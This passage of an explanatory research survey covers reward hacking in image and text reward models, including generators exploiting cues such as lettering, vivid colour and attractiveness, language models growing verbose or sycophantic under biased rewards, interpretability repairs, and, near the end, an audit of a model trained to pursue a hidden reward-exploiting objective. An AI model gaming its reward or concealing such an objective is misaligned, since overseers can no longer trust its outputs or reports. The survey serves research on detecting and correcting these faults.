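CLIP had only two answers to choose from, so its accuracy of 33.9% means it chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Across 99 CLIP-like models, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes lowered it more. The two LLaVA models use the same image network, so the improvement from 58.0% to 84.9% probably comes from the larger language model. One CLIP-style design scored between 68% and 92% depending on its training data, and it did worse when researchers had used OpenAI's CLIP to select the training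 images.

The newest model in this test dates from May 2025, and comparable figures for 2026 models are hard to find. Researchers were still proposing defences in 2026, including *QuISE* (2026), so the problem has not gone away. A small drop in accuracy on photographs is limited reassurance for a reward model, because the test used the same sticky notes for every model, while training a generator can test thousands of ways of writing a word and reinforce those that raise the reward.

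Text also appears in current exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes generators that add gigantic lettering to satisfy rewards for rendering text. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports garbled writing, for example on a napkin, in images whose prompts had asked for no text. The reward model in that study used a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model and about 5 million human votes. This may not be the same fault as with the turtles, because the voters themselves may have liked images with lettering.

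### One generator trained on different rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. One reward was HPS (Human Preference Score), a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third was a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked scores from reward models that were not used to train the generator in that run.

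| Training reward | Look of the images | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detector, image-text judge |
| Object detector | Simple scenes centred on the objects | Object detector | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality |
| Image-text judge | Simple scenes centred on the objects | Image-text judge | HPS, aesthetic score, technical quality |

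Training on HPS alone began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated and unrealistic. Three broader measures of preference, prompt matching and overall quality did not consistently improve under any of the rewards.

Hong and colleagues regard these mismatched scores as direct evidence of reward hacking. But the other scores also come from imperfect reward models. If HPS favours vivid colour, a plain but accurate picture could get a lower HPS score without being worse.

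The images are stronger evidence. Under all four rewards, they often contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or merged objects, including a human body with a bear's head. A detector can recognise a racket with a warped frame, and HPS can give a high score to a vivid scene with an extra arm.

### Pairs of clean and distorted images

To measure this blind spot, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, but people had marked one as distorted and the other as free of distortion. A reward model gets 1 point if it scores the clean image higher, 0 if it scores it lower, and half a point for a tie. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 0.53.

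| Reward model | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Distorted image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| Object detector | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| Image-text judge | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

ImageReward is another model trained on human preferences, and ArtifactReward is the team's own addition. A tie counts as half a point, which is the average result of breaking it with a coin toss. This scoring can give similar results to models with different faults. The detector's 0.58 is close to HPS's 0.53, but the detector was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where it gave the images different scores. Its main problem is that it usually gives both images the same score, and those ties provide no information about the distortion for training.

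HPS always gives the clean and distorted images different scores, but the scores hardly depend on distortion. It scored the clean image higher 108 times, and choosing at random would pick the clean image 101 times on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The aesthetic score rated the clean image higher only 84 times, which is harder to explain by chance and suggests that it slightly favours distorted images.

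A distorted image is therefore about as likely as a clean one to receive the higher HPS score. As in the drawer task, training makes a kind of output more common when it scores above average, so training on HPS does little to reduce distortion. If vivid images are also more often distorted, training on HPS will increase both vividness and distortion. In one example, with shoes and a chair, HPS scored the clean image 0.329 and the distorted one 0.336, while the detector and the image-text judge each scored the two images equally.

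Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between the clean and distorted images' scores, so a reward model that is right half the time could still penalise distortion on average, if the gaps are larger when it is right. Average scores for each set would show whether this happens, but Hong and colleagues report only the counts and a few examples.

### A separate reward for distortion

ArtifactReward asks an existing vision-language model, with 7 billion parameters, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. Its score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

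$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Hong and colleagues improved the wording of the question without changing the model's weights. They began with a simple question and about 200 labelled images. In each round, they had a language model examine the mistakes and rewrite the question, then kept the best versions for the next round. One resulting version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

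The accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high, because Hong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test pairs separate from the images used to improve the question.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and trained the generator again. They evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt (weighted 0.7 in the overall score), realism (0.2) and aesthetics (0.1). The table covers the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

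| Generator and training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2783 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.3587 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.3799 |
| 7B, before training | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4685 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.4514 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 | 0.4881 |

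For the smaller generator, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.4515 to 0.5760 and lowered aesthetics from 0.6115 to 0.5470. Consistency barely changed, so the 0.0212 gain in overall score came almost entirely from realism. The smaller generator's aesthetic score fell only when the reward included HPS, and it rose when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the detector or the image-text judge alone. The larger generator's aesthetic score also fell slightly, from 0.5975 to 0.5840, when they added ArtifactReward to the image-text judge. They attribute the losses to less exaggerated colour. If GPT-4o also favours vivid images, the true loss may be smaller than the measured one.

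The table also complicates the claim that HPS training was reward hacking, because the training improved the smaller generator on all three measures. The larger generator's aesthetic score rose, but its images became less realistic and worse overall. This may be because HPS can separate bad images from passable ones but is a poor guide among images that are already good. The results of Ban and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained two stronger generators on their preference reward (plus, for Ideogram-4, a reward for correctly rendered text), and a vision-language judge compared the results with images from the original versions. After training, FLUX.2-dev won 51% of its comparisons, but Ideogram-4, which human voters rate higher, won only 27%.

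### Whether the distortion reward can be exploited

Hong and colleagues did not test whether a generator can exploit ArtifactReward. They never trained on it alone, and they report no check for images that score highly even though people see distortions in them. They did show that training on the other rewards hardly raises the ArtifactReward score, and that adding ArtifactReward usually improves ratings from other automatic judges, including GPT-4o. This is useful evidence against a simple exploit, but those judges may miss some of the same distortions.

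ArtifactReward is itself a learned reward with an error rate of about 20% on the paired test, so a generator can probably exploit it. The generator could produce an almost empty picture, which contains few artefacts. It could also make distortions look intentional, because the question includes an instruction to ignore deliberate styles. The other rewards probably limit both strategies. For example, an empty picture would fail the object detector.

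Ban and colleagues tested a safer way to use such a detector. They examined 205 images on which their trained generator had done worse than the original, and found two recurring exploits: garbled text and photographic realism where the prompt had asked for another style. They then had a vision-language model look for both during training. Write $z$ for the preference reward after subtracting its average, and let $v$ be 1 if the model finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. The reward becomes

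$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0).$$

An image with $z=1.5$ and garbled text gets 0 instead of 1.5. An image with $z=-0.5$ keeps its score whether or not it contains garbled text. The detector can therefore cancel a positive reward but never add one, so the generator earns no reward just for producing images that pass the detector.

The generator trained with this veto won 63% of comparisons with the original. It won 53% when Ban and colleagues added the detector's verdict as an extra reward, as ArtifactReward does. When the main reward was PickScore, a public preference model, the generator won 57% with the veto and 42% with the added reward. This suggests that adding ArtifactReward to other rewards may not be the best way to use it. However, Ban and colleagues did not test ArtifactReward itself, and each result comes from a single training run.

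The veto only covers exploits that someone has noticed and written a detector for. It did not improve the overall win rate, which was 64% without any exploit detection. The runs with and without the veto failed on different prompts, and averaging the two generators' weights gave the best result, 66%. Voters on the Arena leaderboard, which the team's company runs, rated this combined generator 69 points above the original.

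### Finding the cues in image reward models

Hong and colleagues inferred from the images produced by training that HPS favours saturated colour. A more direct test would raise the saturation of a fixed set of images in small steps and record how their scores change. Ban and colleagues tried to prevent this bias in their own reward model by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of its training images, so that vivid colour would be a less reliable sign of the preferred image. They don't report how much this helped.

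Rewards other than HPS can also increase saturation. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports stronger colour and contrast in a virtual clothing try-on system after training on a general quality score. Other rewards favour other features. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows that, late in training, images gained people nobody had requested and drifted towards an animation style.

Few studies apply saliency maps or analyse internal features to find out what image reward models respond to. *DiT-Reward* (2026) examines the layers of a reward model built on an image generator and shows that the generator's features already contain much of the information needed to predict human preferences. It doesn't identify any spurious cues.

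Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) report the closest equivalent to the edited gridworld moves in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They used an image editor to vary 40 attributes, such as hair colour or nose shape, one at a time in 100 photographs of faces. Across the resulting 16,000 images, they measured how closely the strength of each edit correlated with the reward. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of five human-preference models, reaching 0.68 for a version of HPS. For ImageReward it was only 0.30. Plain CLIP showed no such pattern, so the preference training probably introduced it.

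An edit towards "attractive" probably changes several features, including apparent age, and may also produce a cleaner image. To address the second concern, Mannering and colleagues scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, a newer preference model trained partly on real photographs. The scores still had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness.

The cue already influenced people's judgements. In a study with 47 participants, people tended to rank images of real faces higher when they found the faces more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference. The instructions used to collect ImageReward's data emphasised fidelity and matching the prompt, which may explain its weaker bias and perhaps also its better result on the distorted pairs.

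Optimising the reward exploited this cue. Mannering and colleagues asked a generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise for 20 steps to raise the HPS score. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even as the image moved further from the prompt, with a separate classifier's estimate of attractiveness rising from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their repair adjusts each score $S$ according to the estimated attractiveness $A$:

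$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

They choose the two constants so that $\hat S$ contains as little information as possible about $A$ while staying close to $S$. For one generator's images, the adjustment reduced the correlation with HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09. It needs a classifier for the known cue, and a generator trained on the adjusted score could also exploit the classifier's errors.

A reward that people can read might make such cues easier to notice. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) replaces the single score with a weighted list of written criteria. But readable criteria can still reward the wrong images. In the clothing experiments in *When Rubrics Fail*, training on pass-or-fail criteria blurred the fabric, probably because a smooth garment has no fine pattern to get wrong.

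## Surface cues found inside language reward models

Reward models that score text also learn spurious cues, and researchers have looked inside them more closely than inside those that score images. A language reward model is usually a language model with a new final step, the reward head. The network turns a prompt and a response into a vector $h$, and the head turns $h$ into a single number:

$$r = w^\top h + b.$$

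A reward model is trained to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one, so it may learn to reward length, tidy formatting, flattery or a confident tone if the chosen responses tend to have them.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of formatting with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs good and bad responses to the same prompts in different styles. Compared with the worse response, the better response has better formatting in Easy pairs, equal formatting in Normal pairs and worse formatting in Hard pairs. The reward model from Tulu 3, an open training project, chose the better response in 91.9% of Easy pairs, 73.8% of Normal pairs and 33.9% of Hard pairs.

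Length has a similar effect. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 pairs of responses in which people preferred the shorter one. The longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models scored the shorter response higher in only 32.8% of these pairs on average, and one did so in only 20.3%. Some of the people's choices were probably careless, but an average so far below 50% suggests that the models reward length or formatting directly.

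A language model trained on such a reward can exploit it. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the reward model that had scored 20.3%, the language model's average response grew from 274 to 331 words. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as a judge, rated the responses as more unnecessarily verbose (0.74, up from 0.53) but hardly better in quality (4.29 out of 10, up from 4.24).

Saliency maps, which had limits even on Atari frames, are poorly suited to these cues. Length and tone are properties of the whole response, so there is no single region to blur. Most recent work therefore examines the network's internal activity.

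### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each concept over many entries and uses each entry for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting the list as a sum of a few features, chosen from a much larger set.

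Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a common version. For an activity vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the surviving features, multiplied by their strengths. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error

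$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2.$$

Suppose $x$ has two entries, $b$ is zero, and there are three features with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, which the encoder also uses to compute strengths. For $x=(1.2,1.6)$ the strengths are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $K=1$ the autoencoder keeps only the largest strength and reconstructs $x$ exactly, as $2.0\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.2,1.6)$. Without the third feature, it would need two features to reconstruct $x$ exactly. Because the autoencoder may use only a few features at a time, training favours directions that match common patterns in the data.

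Real autoencoders are far larger. Zhang and colleagues used 65,536 features for a layer of 4,096 entries, with 192 features active at once. Other versions penalize the total strength of the features instead of fixing $K$.

This training does not label features. To label one, researchers collect the passages where it is most active, and a person or another language model describes what those passages have in common.

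A feature's label describes when the feature is active, but not whether it affects the reward. One way to test the effect is to set the feature to zero, reconstruct the activations, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes. This isolates the feature but depends on the autoencoder reconstructing the activations accurately. Another way is to score an edited input, such as the same response without its bold type. This needs no autoencoder, but the edit may change more than the intended property.

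### Suppressing the features for formatting

SteerRM combines the two tests. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold type, then strip out the markup while keeping the wording. Filtering left 500 pairs, split equally among chat, reasoning, mathematics and code. They ran both versions of each answer through a reward model and recorded how much more active each feature was in the Markdown version.

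The researchers wanted features that respond to Markdown strongly and consistently. For each feature, they took the average increase and how much that increase varied between pairs, and rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. They then divided the average by the variation. A feature with an average of 0.6 and a variation of 0.2 scores 3, while one with a larger but less consistent response, 0.9 and 0.6, scores 1.5. They kept the ten highest-scoring features.

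Sun and colleagues used existing public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, the language model underlying all six reward models in the main test. The autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' activity well only in the first ten layers, probably because reward training had changed the later ones, so the researchers searched only the first ten. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3.

When the reward model scores a response, SteerRM sets the ten features to zero and passes on the reconstructed activity. The reward model's weights don't change, and scoring takes about 10–15% more computation. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench with and without SteerRM.

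| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

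On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard pairs and fell by 5.1 on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal pairs. A successful repair should cause some loss on Easy pairs, because the better response in those pairs had scored higher partly due to its formatting.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, suppressing the ten formatting features narrowed the average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 41.9 points to 29.5. They write that the suppression eliminates format-based differences, but about 70% of the gap remained. The remainder may come from other formatting features or from other differences in style, such as length. On the Skywork model, suppressing up to 50 features brought Easy and Hard accuracy closer together.

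Reconstruction could itself have caused the changes. Even with no feature suppressed, it moved the Skywork model's scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer, and Sun and colleagues don't report RM-Bench accuracy for reconstruction alone. A test with fewer text pairs partly fills this gap and suggests that the improvement depends on which features SteerRM suppresses. When they selected features from only 50 pairs, three of the ten were the same as before, and Hard accuracy rose by 0.8 points while Easy accuracy fell by 8.1. With 100 pairs, Hard accuracy rose by 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 with 500.

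Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler repair without an autoencoder, in which they averaged the difference in activity between the Markdown and plain versions and subtracted it at each selected layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%. On the Skywork model, Easy accuracy dropped to 20.8% and Hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, so the model now strongly favoured plain text. They conclude that the average difference mixes formatting with content. However, they always subtracted the full difference, and subtracting only part of it might have done less damage.

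A feature can have the same meaning in two reward models but a different role in their scores. When Sun and colleagues used the ten Skywork features on the Tulu 3 model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, the best result on the Hard pairs, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%.

The method also raised the Hard accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 from 39.1% to 44.8%. In a small test of politeness, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features brought it to 66.0%.

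All these tests used fixed responses. Sun and colleagues did not train a language model on the repaired reward, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would learn to exploit other formatting.

### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer changes only the head's weights $w$, not the network's activity. Liu and colleagues first train an encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder, but assign features to seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The length feature, for example, has to follow differences in word count and change in the right direction when someone lengthens or shortens a response.

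They then find the direction in which the network's final vector $h$ changes along with an attribute's feature $z_a$. This is the covariance $C_a=\mathrm{Cov}(h,z_a)$. The edit removes some of that direction from the head:

$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the new reward has no linear correlation with the feature, because its covariance with $z_a$ is

$$w'^\top C_a = w^\top C_a - w^\top C_a = 0.$$

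If $w=(2,1)$ and $C_a=(3,4)$, then $w^\top C_a=10$ and $C_a^\top C_a=25$. The edit subtracts $0.4\times(3,4)$, which leaves $w'=(0.8,-0.6)$, and $0.8\times3-0.6\times4=0$.

For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs by at most two percentage points. On a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how closely the reward follows each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four edits. This step needs the new responses and their scores, but not people's choices between them.

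The table gives average accuracy over five reward models. The rewrites in the third column are pairs of responses that differ mainly in one of the attributes.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned on rewrites | Fine-tuned with RRM, an earlier method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 52.5 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| People preferred the shorter response | 32.8 | 37.0 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
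| JudgeBiasBench, surface qualities | 67.0 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 73.9 |

The first two benchmarks contain only pairs in which style points to the wrong response, so a reward that just penalised length and formatting would also do well on them. SteerRM does worse on Easy pairs, a kind of loss that such benchmarks don't measure. The cap on lost accuracy for ordinary pairs gives some protection against this.

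Training on the edited reward gives better evidence. Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 285 words instead of 331, the verbosity score was 0.58 instead of 0.74, and the quality rating was higher, at 4.53. With Llama 3.2 3B, the edited reward reduced the sycophancy score from 0.11 to 0.03 and left quality about the same. The quality ratings come from another language model, which may have its own biases, but the word counts don't depend on it.

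Liu and colleagues also tested whether the direction that an autoencoder assigns to a feature is the right one to remove. When they edited the head along the decoder's direction instead of the covariance, the average gains from a single edit fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks to about half a point on each. Finding a feature that tracks length therefore does not by itself show how length enters the reward.

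An ordinary autoencoder, trained without the attribute labels, had no feature that tracked the attributes closely. The average correlation between an attribute and its best-matching feature was 0.26, compared with 0.55 for the supervised autoencoder. For one of the five reward models, however, the ordinary autoencoder led to a larger gain on the Hard pairs.

### Building features into the reward and its data

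Zhang and colleagues put the features into the reward model itself, which they call SARM. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, discard the layers above it, and attach a head that reads the features directly:

$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i.$$

They then keep the encoder fixed and train the head and the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs. Every reward is a sum over the few active features, so anyone can list what contributed to it, and changing one weight $w_i$ affects only responses in which feature $i$ is active. In a safety test, adjusting one weight raised the scores of safe answers to risky prompts and left other scores nearly unchanged.

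This transparency did not reduce accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a standard Skywork model. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4. However, the lower layers change during reward training, so a feature may no longer mean what it meant when the autoencoder learned it. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by labeling the features after reward training.

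In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a reward model's features to find influential training data. They train the model on about 102,000 safety preferences, fit an autoencoder to it, and score each feature by how much more active it is in chosen responses than in rejected ones. GPT-4o rates the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and the researchers use the 32 with the top rating to compute a safety score for each preference pair.

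To test the scores, Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the 5% of pairs that scored highest and retrained the smaller of their two reward models. Its accuracy on safety fell from 92.3 to 71.8, but its accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall. Reversing random labels left safety accuracy at 92.8, and removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised it to 94.2. The work concerns safety, but the same ranking could in principle find pairs that teach a preference for length.

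| Method | Labelled preferences | Other material | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | None | 500 paired texts and an existing autoencoder | None |
| BiasReducer | About 67,000 pairs | Text measurements and rewrites for seven attributes | A small encoder; the reward head is edited directly |
| SAFER | About 102,000 pairs | GPT-4o ratings of features | An autoencoder, then the reward model again |
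| SARM | About 80,000 pairs | A billion tokens of general text | An autoencoder, then a new reward model |

SteerRM takes the least work when the cue is already known and a suitable autoencoder exists. SARM is more useful for building a new reward model, but it can't explain the scores of an existing one.

### When a feature has the wrong label

All this work relies on feature labels at some stage, and automatic labels can miss the cue. One feature that SteerRM selected was labelled "terms related to software installation and usage instructions", but its strongest examples contain Markdown headings and code blocks. Another had a label about data structures and functions in programming, but it responds to the marks for bold and italic type. Both labels describe the subject of the passages and omit their formatting, so an engineer searching the labels for "formatting" would have missed both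 features.

Similar doubts apply to some other labels. In SARM, a feature labelled as ethical considerations adds to the reward, but its first listed example is a stock closing line inviting further questions. In SAFER, the leading feature has a label about engaging in or promoting harmful content, yet the feature is more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. It may detect the harmful topic, which a refusal also mentions.

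Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, measured how far such a label can mislead. They took 1,000 attempts at reasoning problems that had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones, and trained an autoencoder on a language model's activity while it read them. They compared the two groups using the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups form tight, separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only the features that individually separated the groups.

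These features may largely have distinguished finished solutions from unfinished ones, rather than good reasoning from bad. A simple classifier given only word and phrase frequencies also separated high-reward attempts from the others, with an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out examples. An attempt's length, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box together gave an AUROC of 0.70, though with wide variation. Among high-reward attempts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others.

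The clusters also came partly from the selection. A general-purpose autoencoder not trained on these attempts had no feature that passed the same selection test. Nagilla and colleagues therefore attribute the 0.79 to fitting to this particular set of examples. Their study is small, uses single runs, and examines a language model rather than a reward model, but the same labelling problem applies to reward models.

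One proposed remedy is to run a plain text classifier before giving a feature a name like "sound reasoning". Editing the text would test the name more directly. If the boxed answer is deleted from a good attempt, a feature that tracks sound reasoning should stay active on the remaining steps, while one that tracks completeness should become less active.

### Is it necessary to look inside?

The main objection to this line of work, raised in a forum discussion of autoencoders for preference models, is that people can already find strong cues such as length by reading the highest-scoring outputs. The studies above do little to answer this objection. Sun and colleagues knew about Markdown before they searched for its features, and BiasReducer starts from a list of seven known attributes, so in both cases interpretation helped to correct a model's reliance on a known cue rather than to discover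 a new one.

The influence of known cues can also be reduced without using any internal features. During reward training, *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to neutralise the formatting, wordiness or tone of a chosen response while trying to preserve its content. It then measures how much the chosen response's lead over the rejected one changes. If the lead is 1.0 originally and 0.6 and 0.8 after two edits, the average change is 0.3, and the pair gets 0.7 of its normal training weight. Pairs whose order reverses lose further weight, down to a minimum of 0.1.

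With a 4-billion-parameter model, DynaCF raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% and on Normal pairs from 74.4% to 78.2%, while Easy accuracy hardly changed (91.3% to 91.1%). SteerRM achieved a similar gain on Hard pairs but lost about five points on Easy ones. The studies used different reward models, so this comparison is rough. DynaCF requires training the reward model from preferences and repeating its measurements as the model changes. Hard accuracy fell to 38.5% when the weights were computed only once, before training.

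The BiasReducer experiments provide the closest direct comparison. Fine-tuning on rewritten responses without any feature edits improved the three benchmarks by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points, while editing the head improved them by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9. These results favour internal features for repair, though again not for discovery.

The best reason to look inside a reward model is that some cues may be too rare or subtle for a reader to notice in high-scoring outputs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, discovering a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited biases that this second stage had never rewarded, so it had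 apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

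That team failed with outputs alone, but it lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show that the other teams succeeded because of autoencoders. The training documents also described the biases in plain words, which gave the other teams something to search for, and no such description exists when a reward model picks up a cue by accident.
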